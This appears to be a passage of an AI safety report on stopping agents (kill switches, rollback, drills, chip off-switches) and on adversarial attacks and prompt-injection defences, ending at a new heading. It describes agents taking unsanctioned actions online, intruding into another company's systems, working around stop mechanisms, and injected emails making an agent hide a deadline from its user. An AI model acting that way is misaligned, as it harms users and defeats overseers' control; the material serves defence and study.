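Narrow stops cause less disruption, but they require the operator to know what the agent is using. If the wholesaler revokes the bank login, the harness may retry, use another tool or find another route, such as emailing a colleague in accounts to ask them to make the payment. Some services check a credential only at login, so an agent with an open session may keep its access for a while. Broad stops leave the agent fewer ways to continue but affect more people. The model's provider could shut down the servers that run the model, but this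 would also cut off its other customers, and the harness would still hold any request it had already received. Neither the wholesaler nor the provider controls both the servers and the bank account.

### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

Engineers have dealt with many of these difficulties in older machines. Safety standards for machinery distinguish an immediate stop, which cuts the power at once, from a controlled stop, which halts the machine before cutting the power. Escalators use both. On the Washington Metro, an ordinary "glide stop" slowed the steps to a halt within 60 inches, while the emergency button took effect immediately and could throw riders off balance.

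Perez compares four kinds of stop, of which the escalator's is the simplest. The danger is visible, stopping is usually safe, and anyone present may press the button. Somebody still has to decide how prominent the button should be. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered clear signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled him. Boston's transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons after a fatal escalator accident in February 2026. When the same escalator trapped a second rider that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in February.

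Agents often have no equivalent of this button. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. The child can see the fire but lacks the permissions needed to stop the oven.

A chemical plant is harder to stop because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting power at the wrong moment can cause the release operators want to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order. The plant also has layers of protection, from alarms and automatic shutdown to relief valves and physical containment. In a common design, losing power or the control signal moves the process towards its safe state, so a broken wire causes a shutdown instead of preventing one.

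Stopping one train affects the trains behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and put small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, and if no further signal came, he had to treat that as a danger signal.

When a passenger pulls the alarm on a modern train between stations, it alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This can go wrong if nobody tells the passengers that the train may keep moving. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, which worked as designed, but they saw no response and about thirteen of them climbed down onto the track.

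Perez's fourth kind is the agentic AI system, where a stop may have to be safe, correctly ordered, authenticated and coordinated all at once. Developers, companies that use agents and infrastructure providers can each stop only part of such a system, whereas a railway had one rule book for everyone on the line. Perez adds that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, while a capable agent may work out how the stop mechanism operates and get around it. But software has an advantage over a chemical plant, because an operator can often freeze a process with its memory intact, examine it, and decide later whether to continue.

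### Safe states, partial stops and rollback

The 2013 Lac-Mégantic disaster in Quebec shows how switching a machine off can remove what was keeping it safe. A freight train loaded with crude oil was parked overnight on a slope, held by hand brakes and air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. With no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, the pressure leaked away, and the train rolled down into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

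Stopping an agent can also do harm if it is regulating a cooling system, or repeatedly renewing a temporary block on a suspicious bank account, and nothing takes over. Its operator therefore has to define a safe state for each task in advance. For the wholesaler's agent, this might mean that it can send no new instructions, somebody has a list of every instruction already sent and its status at the bank, and a named employee is responsible for the invoices still due.

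An operator can restrict an agent in stages before shutting it down completely. The wholesaler could first require approval for every payment, then limit the agent to reading invoices, then cut its network connections, and only then end the process. Perez distinguishes soft stops, which reduce an agent's permissions or its access to tools, from hard stops, which revoke its identity and authorisations. OpenAI took partial measures in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued to develop it.

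A partial stop disrupts less if the alarm turns out to be false, so staff can use it earlier and on weaker evidence, but the agent keeps running with whatever access it has left. The order of the steps also matters. If the wholesaler shuts down the harness before revoking the bank login, a scheduled job or a second copy of the agent can still use the login. If it cuts the power first, it may corrupt the logs that would show which payments went out.

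Rollback means returning a system to an earlier condition, and it works best when designers prepare for it. A harness can move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, hold outgoing payments for an hour, or group database changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Perez reports that many deployed agents still lack such safeguards. According to Information Security Buzz, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told companies in earlier guidance to put resilience and reversibility before efficiency until standards and security tools improve.

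Rolling back the customer records to last night's copy would also erase the correct changes employees had made since. Some effects last even after every setting is back to normal. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and their capacity takes days to return.

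### How much happens before the halt

When an agent does harm at a steady rate, the total before it halts is

harm = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes two duplicate payments a minute, averaging $400 each, so the loss grows by $800 a minute. A monitoring program raises an alert after 15 minutes, an employee takes 30 minutes to investigate and decide, and the bank takes one minute to block the login. The agent runs for 46 minutes and overpays by $36,800. The table shows the effect of different improvements.

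| Change | Time before the halt | Duplicate payments made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 minutes | $36,800 |
| The bank blocks the login instantly | 45 minutes | $36,000 |
| The alert blocks the login automatically | 16 minutes | $12,800 |
| The agent works at a quarter of its speed | 46 minutes | $9,200 |
| The bank holds every payment for an hour and cancels on request | 46 minutes | None |

A faster off switch hardly helps here, because almost all of the delay comes before anyone uses it. The fourth row also assumes that the monitoring program still needs only 15 minutes to raise its alert. If the program raises its alert after 30 duplicates, the slower agent takes an hour to trigger it, runs for 91 minutes in total and loses $18,200. When a single action does all the damage, as when one command deletes everything in an inbox, the formula is no use and only a check before the action helps.

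Most companies leave the decision to stop an agent to a person or do not intervene. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, in which only 11% reported automatically blocking agents that exceed their task. Another 38% rely on a person's approval, and 24% only keep a record.

According to Gulf News, OpenAI says that after its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Like the driver on the Metropolitan Railway, they have to treat the lack of an all-clear as danger. At the wholesaler's rate of loss, 30 minutes would still cost $24,000, so a company has to base the limit on how much harm its agent can do in that time.

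Detection requires somebody to understand an alarm as well as receive it. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, the control room received several high-pressure alarms. The staff blamed them on a familiar condensate problem, and a release of toxic methyl mercaptan killed four workers.

Some warning signs appear before an agent causes harm. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. If an agent takes a step every ten seconds, that is an average of 37 seconds of warning, enough for an automatic block but probably not for a person to step in. The 95% figure also doesn't measure how often the monitor would stop an agent that wasn't about to do anything wrong.

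In July 2026, agents in one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts that the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it found no resulting harm outside the test. The hour includes the time taken to decide to stop the runs and to stop them, but not the time the agents were active before anyone noticed the transfers.

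### Stopping a large group of agents

A company may detect harm and still not know whose agent is causing it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Perez, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

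Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its systems, but stopping them required access to OpenAI's machines. A victim in this position can protect only itself until someone identifies the source of the attack. If the wholesaler had needed four days to find out which program was making the duplicate payments, it would have lost about $4.6 million.

The incident also shows the weakness of plans to stop agents one at a time. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* cites an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

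Suppose an operator needs five seconds to find and end each of 1,200 agents. The last one stops after 100 minutes, and the average agent keeps running for 50. Together they do about 1,000 hours of work after the order to stop. If the operator can instead spend five seconds cutting off something they all depend on, such as access to the model, the agents do only 100 minutes of work in total. Stopping them individually might never succeed if they can start others. If each started one new agent an hour, the group would initially gain 20 a minute, while the operator ended only 12.

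An operator therefore needs a way to stop the whole group, which requires knowing what the agents share. This might be a model account, a set of credentials, a network or a pool of servers. Perez also suggests the channel through which the agents communicate, though his list omits it. Closing that channel does not halt any of the agents, but it can keep them from coordinating while the operator works on stopping them.

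### Keeping the stop out of the agent's reach

A stop routine inside the harness fails if the harness freezes. It may also fail if the agent can edit the harness's files, as a programming agent sometimes can. Perez argues that the mechanisms that check and carry out a stop order should operate independently of the agent, so that the agent can neither decide whether a valid order applies to it nor disable the enforcement mechanism.

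The NCSC gave similar advice on 20 August 2026. According to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026), the agency warned that agents can do things nobody intended or approved, and urged organisations to limit agents' access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the agency told organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. The agency recommended blocking network connections by default where possible and allowing only those the task requires.

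The NCSC also advised separating, where possible, the place where the agent runs, its supporting infrastructure, and the service that runs the model. If the wholesaler's harness, its password store and its connection to the model are all on one server, an agent that gains control of that server may be able to interfere with all of them. If they are separate, the operator can close the connection to the model from a machine the agent has never had access to. According to Gulf News, the NCSC says that ending the agent's processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may also need to restrict its network access and interrupt its link to the model.

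DIGIT reports that the agency considers an isolated environment with no outside connection the most robust approach for especially risky work, with the necessary tools and information downloaded beforehand. This would suit an agent that analyses malicious software, but the wholesaler's agent has to reach the bank to do its job, so the wholesaler has to rely on limits on the amounts, recipients and speed of payment.

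Designers can also make access expire unless somebody renews it. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes this for agents that maintain broadband networks. Each agent would get a credential that lasts only for the maintenance period, and any task it delegates would inherit the same limits. If the operator lost contact with the agent, its access would still expire. A separate stop system gives attackers another target, though, and an expiring credential can cut off an agent halfway through a change it should have finished.

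### Stand-down drills

An organisation can test its stop mechanism with a drill. Homeland Security Newswire describes a stand-down drill, which checks whether an agent can still reach any systems or is still acting after it receives the order to stop. It recommends giving agents no access to systems until they pass, and drilling agents together if they will work as a team.

Tsipursky proposes a test in which an authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless, simulated changes to make, including a notification waiting to go out to a supplier and an account update in a queue. Halfway through, the organisation withdraws the agent's permission and independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened. A green light on a dashboard does not count as evidence, because other parts of the system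 may still be acting. Eurasia Review describes an imagined military logistics system in which the main interface acknowledges the order to stop while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service.

These drills avoid one weakness of the experiments in which models received shutdown notices. A model may behave differently if it suspects a test, but a revoked password stops working either way. However, a drill with a fresh test agent can miss things that build up during real work, such as extra credentials or forgotten scheduled jobs.

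One successful drill is weak evidence that a stop mechanism works. If the drills are independent, 20 successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below nearly 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. An organisation can run that many simulated drills by automating them, and can time each stage, but it cannot easily automate the step where an employee has to notice the alert and decide. Eurasia Review recommends that defence programmes also show that their staff can continue essential work without the AI, since people will hesitate to stop a system they cannot do without.

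### Commercial kill switches, copies and chips

Companies have begun to sell kill switches for agents. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes one from the security company CrowdStrike, which lets a customer's security team end an agent's process, prevent it from restarting and block its access to the customer's network. The product combines several of the layers in the table. Blocking restarts is useful because a process that has only been ended can often start again.

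Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, objected that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, stopping it in time and proving afterwards what it did. The wholesaler's figures support his point about timing, because instant enforcement saved only $800 of $36,800. Parnes also works in the industry, but his objection does not depend on whose product is better.

A customer's kill switch also cannot reach agents on machines outside the customer's control. Similarly, according to Gulf News, model providers can control their own service but not versions that others run independently. If a provider stops answering one customer's requests, a harness that can use several models may switch to another. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the new edition of the Singapore Consensus, estimate that models whose weights anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced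 closed ones. An agent that loses access to a leading model could therefore continue with a somewhat weaker downloadable one, and nobody could withdraw every copy of it.

Stopping copies of an agent across many companies requires the companies to cooperate, and no single company can force the others to. Perez compares this with the containment of Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together, but one participant said the coalition could not force its members to do anything because they would have left.

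Some researchers want to build the stop mechanism into the chips that run advanced models. Perez cites a 2025 proposal by James Petrie for off-switches in these chips, along with related designs in which a chip keeps working only if its authorisation is regularly renewed. In one version, by Petrie and Onni Aarne, the authorisation would come from the manufacturer or a regulator. A chip would halt when its authorisation ran out, so nobody would have to send a stop order to every machine. This would work for any model running on the chip, including a copy that its developer no longer controlled.

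The length of the authorisation determines how quickly such a stop takes effect. If each authorisation lasts a week and chips renew at different times, they keep running for three and a half days on average after the decision to stop renewing, and some for nearly seven. A one-hour authorisation cuts the average to 30 minutes, but if the renewal service went down for more than an hour, every chip that depends on it would halt, including those running harmless work for hospitals and banks.

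Perez considers renewable authorisation only a partial answer, because somebody still has to decide whether to renew it, and on what evidence. It would also have no effect on chips that lack this control. Existing export controls restrict who can acquire advanced chips, but not how their owners operate them.

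## Attacks through a system's inputs, and defences against them

A stop mechanism limits the damage after an agent starts to misbehave, while defences against adversarial attacks try to prevent an attacker from causing the misbehaviour. Researchers have studied these defences longest in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck", because it is easy to define exactly what the attacker may do and what counts as success.

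### Small changes to an image

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. Szegedy and colleagues described such examples for image classifiers in 2013. People often cannot see the change, but it works because the attacker searches for the change that increases the model's error the most.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Under the usual rules, the attacker may change each number by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

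A simplified classifier shows why small changes to an image can be enough to change the answer. Suppose it multiplies each of the image's 3,072 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. The numbers are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the attacker can change each by 0.031. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the attacker changes every number in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, so they would typically shift the total by only about 0.02. Real networks are more complicated, but many respond to small changes in roughly this additive way, which is one of several proposed explanations for adversarial examples.

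An ordinary network may have no resistance to attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined one that classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but got none right under attack.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the correct answer for the altered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

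min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The symbols are easiest to read from the inside out:

- x is an image and y is its correct label.
- δ (delta) is the change the attacker adds, and S is the set of changes the rules allow. Here S contains every change that moves no number by more than 8/255.
- f_θ is the network, and θ (theta) stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
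- L is the loss, which is larger the further the network's answer is from the correct label.
- "max over δ in S" picks the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible.
- E is the average of this worst-case loss over the images and labels the network is meant to handle.
- "min over θ" means that training looks for the parameters that make the average as small as possible.

Ordinary training minimises the same average with δ fixed at zero. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because of the inner maximum. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a short search for each image. Ten search steps are common, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that they multiply the computation for each round of training by nine.

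### What a certified defence guarantees

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Testers cannot try every change, so they run several strong attacks and measure the share of images on which all of them fail. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the network on more images.

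Certified defences give a lower limit on a network's accuracy under attack. They can prove that no change up to a stated size will alter the network's answer for a given image. One common method classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. A small change to the image can shift the vote only by a limited amount, so a large enough majority shows, with a small statistical risk of error, that the answer would stay the same. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and proven stable.

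The guarantee covers only the kind and size of change in the proof, so it does not apply if an attacker rotates the image or sticks a printed patch on the object. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, also cites evidence that protecting a model against one kind of change can leave it weaker against another. Its main example is DensePure, the best certified method in 2022 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. DensePure's certified accuracy was 77.8% for very small changes, but only 54.6% for somewhat larger ones that people still cannot see. On unaltered photographs it was right 84% of the time, which an ordinary model had achieved four years earlier.

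### Why robust accuracy is still low

RobustBench, a public ranking, tests every network against the same four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of its entries, the newest from 2024, with ordinary networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 entry classified 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. The best ordinary network reached 99.5% without an attack. The robust network therefore made about 13 times as many errors on images that had not been attacked, and it still misclassified about a quarter of images under attack.

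The top entry uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which blocks small variations in a network's internal signals around their average values. This reduces the effect of an attacker's small changes on later stages of the network. MeanSparse supplements adversarial training.

Progress has been slow partly because training robust networks takes so much computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks on as many as 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% robust accuracy. They predict from the trend across many smaller networks that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computing power developers use. Matching human performance would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful chips available in 2024.

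The test itself accounts for some of the gap. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy under attack would also level off near 90%. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a network could get a perfect score only by giving labels that people would reject. The rest of the gap, from about 75% to 90%, is a real weakness of the networks.

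Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They collected images that a network confidently assigned to one category and found that these images varied in about 3,060 independent directions out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same category. Most of the images the network confidently classifies as "cat" look like noise to a person. Because they fill nearly the whole space of possible images, any picture of a dog is close to one of them.

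Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were more robust, as the explanation predicts. This is a correlation, and it does not show how to train a network with fewer. Salvatore and colleagues also calculated distances in a simplified model, where the average squared distance from a random image to the wrong category fell from about 500 to about 50 as the category filled the space. The model shows the right trend, but it cannot explain the attacks' success by itself, because an attack within the usual limit covers a squared distance of at most 3.

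Greater ability does not automatically remove the weakness either. The FAR.AI essay describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent to exploit it, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program.

### How prompt injection works

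An attacker can use prompt injection against a language-model agent by putting ordinary sentences in a web page or an email, such as one the agent reads when a user asks it to check her inbox for urgent messages. The attacker does not need to make an invisible change to the input.

1. The model requests the inbox, and the harness adds the emails to the model's text. One of them comes from the attacker.
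2. The model produces its next output from the whole text. If it treats a passage in the attacker's email as an instruction, it requests the action the attacker wants.
3. The harness carries out the request with the user's own permissions. Nothing in the request shows whose wishes led to it.
4. The model writes a summary for the user, which may not mention the action at all.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an attack meant to make an agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary for the user. The user would see a normal-looking summary and miss the deadline. A log of the agent's actions might reveal the attack, but such logs are long and few users read them.

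Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. A well-designed database receives a command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so it never executes the name as a command, whatever the name contains. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The harness can mark an email to show where it came from, but the markers are part of the input too, and training makes the model likely, but not certain, to follow them.

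Even perfect labels would not resolve every case, because users often want an agent to act on what it reads. For example, a user may tell an agent to do whatever her accountant asked for in the latest email. An agent that ignored all instructions in emails could not do this, so it has to judge which instructions she meant it to follow.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaks by whose intentions the attacker works against. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer by trying to get past the model's refusals, usually to obtain harmful content. Prompt injection is an outsider's attack on the user, for example to copy or delete her files. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection against prompt injection, because a request such as deleting a file is ordinary when it comes from the user.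 NIST, the US standards agency, also calls prompt injection through outside material "agent hijacking", and some researchers call a user's own attempt to get past refusals "direct prompt injection".

### Ranking, filtering and limiting permissions

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source, with the developer's first, the user's second, and text from websites or emails last. During training, the model sees conflicts between these sources and learns to follow the higher-ranked one. This places no burden on the user while the model works, and the agent can still read whatever it needs. But the model has to recognise the source correctly every time, and this learned skill fails on some inputs.

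Methods that change only the model's input, and not the model itself, need fewer resources. The harness can clearly mark outside text, a technique called spotlighting, or repeat the user's request after that text.

A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that inspects incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. It can stop crude attempts, but some malicious instructions, such as a request to delete a temporary file, look harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them will also block genuine messages. If a company's agent reads 10,000 outside messages a day and 10 of them are attacks, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages raises about 100 false alarms a day, or ten for every real attack.

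Limiting an agent's permissions works even when the model is completely fooled. An agent that can read mail but not send it cannot forward a confidential file by email. Bengio and colleagues call this "least privilege" and list it first among their ten principles for managing agents. However, an attacker can still misuse the permissions an agent needs to be useful, such as an inbox agent's permission to mark emails as read.

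### Planning without seeing the data

CaMeL is a design that prevents outside text from determining an agent's actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works and tests it on recent models. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models, one that plans and never sees outside text, and another that reads outside text but has no tools.

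Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be sent to a named colleague. The planning model sees only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has the second model summarise them, and sends the result to the colleague. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Instructions hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but they cannot add a second recipient, because the planning model finished the program before the notes were fetched. The interpreter can also enforce rules about data, such as a ban on sending private information to people without access to it.

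The guarantee covers only the list of possible actions. If the program contains two branches, outside text can still influence which one runs. Outside text can also make the summary false, and the colleague will receive it anyway.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a further gap when agents delegate to each other. In their test, every agent used CaMeL. One agent read a database that contained an attack, and a coordinating agent included a summary of the findings in its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as user instructions and emailed private data to the attacker. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this gap exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, closes the gap by passing instructions and outside data between agents separately.

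Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Without any protection, the rate varied widely between models, at 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for the newer GPT-5.5. They warn that GPT-5.5 may not be immune, since a stronger attacker might do better.

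On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks without attacks, CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The planner has to write its program without access to the data, so it has trouble when the right next step depends on what a document says. A request to follow whatever instructions are in the accountant's email does not fit the design at all. A company might accept this loss for an agent that moves money, but not for one that drafts meeting agendas.

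According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines spotlighting and attack detection with FIDES, a system that controls how information flows through an agent and uses fixed rules to block prompt injection.

### Attackers who know the defence

Many developers test a defence against a fixed collection of attacks that other people wrote before the defence existed, so it can score well simply because the attacks are old. A real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

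Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences in this way. They ran automated searches adapted to each defence, with a large computing budget, and organised a contest in which more than 500 people tried to get past some of the defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. The table gives the results for the defences aimed at prompt injection in agents.

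| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in outside text | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
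| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 95% |

With fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Knowing the defence helped the attacker but was not always necessary. MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about the second run, yet 76% of attacks succeeded even when the attacker's search used no information about it. Defences against jailbreaks did no better, with attacks succeeding 96% to 100% of the time.

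These percentages do not measure how likely a single hostile email is to work. The attackers could make many tries, and the searches against filters received the filter's confidence score after each one, which an outsider might not get. Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether a determined attacker can break a defence, not how much effort that takes. They still consider filters useful as one layer among several, because many real attackers are neither skilled nor patient.

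People are still better than programs at finding attacks that work. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contest's participants together succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives an automated test may therefore fail against a person. Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL, whose protection comes mainly from ordinary software that enforces a plan, so an attacker cannot defeat it just by finding words that the model misjudges.

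The history of image classifiers suggests why training against known attacks fails. Training on a fixed set of altered images did not protect classifiers from new ones. Only training that searched for a new worst case at every step, as in the formula for adversarial training, gave real protection, and only against the kinds of change it searched for. Such a search is much harder with text, because nobody has a limit for the content of emails as simple as "no pixel changes by more than 8 steps".

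### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually send another message. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after about 460. A success rate is therefore of little use without the number of attempts.

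Real attempts are not independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a November 2025 test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have been 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

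The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks give the attacker a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half give none. The average success rate for a single attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 43% of the tasks, and more attempts can't raise this above 50%. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate over many attempts directly.

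### Public competitions

Competitions let large numbers of people attack the same systems. In one competition in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, according to The Decoder. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3.4%. Gray Swan organised the competition and the UK AI Security Institute hosted it.

A later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, dealt only with prompt injection. The UK institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several AI companies helped design it. The agents' 41 kinds of task included handling email, writing code and operating a screen. To win, a participant had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and also hide the attack, so that the agent's final answer revealed nothing. After the organisers removed duplicates, 464 people had made 271,588 attempts against 13 models,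 and 8,648 of those attempts had succeeded.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust overall. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 tasks and on several families of models.

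Participants had advantages that most real attackers lack. They saw the agent's conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. But the test was also easier on the agents than a real attack could be, because each attack had only one turn and could not build on the agent's reply. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the average. So a rate of 0.5% per attempt does not mean that one in 200 hostile emails would succeed in ordinary use.

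### System cards in 2026

Some developers publish attack success rates in their system cards. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's cards. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and the coding result for Claude Opus 4.8, from May. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the comparison that Anthropic published alongside Claude Opus 5 in July.

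| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 | 78.6%; 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt-injection benchmark | 1 | 0.5% |
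| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt-injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Prompt-injection benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Prompt-injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Prompt-injection benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Prompt-injection benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |

The rate for a single model can vary widely between settings, so its lowest rate may not hold elsewhere. Opus 4.6's rate was zero in one setting and nearly 79% in another. For a single attempt, Opus 4.8's rate was 0.5% on the benchmark and 7.03% against an adaptive attacker in a coding environment.

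The benchmark rows are comparable because they use the same test. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the rate within 15 attempts fell by almost two thirds, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 20.8%. However, these results were published by one developer comparing its models with its competitors'. If a benchmark consists of stored attacks, like the one Dziemian and colleagues compiled from their competition, a low rate shows mainly that a model resists attacks people wrote against earlier models.

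The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but if each scenario counts as one trial, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that builds its own harness around the model may not get the same protection. The article adds that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

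A company whose agent receives 10 attacks a day should expect one to succeed about every 50 days if the success rate is 0.2% per attempt, and about every five days if it is 2%. If a successful attack could only misfile an email, the company might accept either rate. If the agent can also pay invoices, one success in 50 days could be too many, and a cap on payments would limit the loss more than a further small improvement in the model.

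## Attacks on the training of a system

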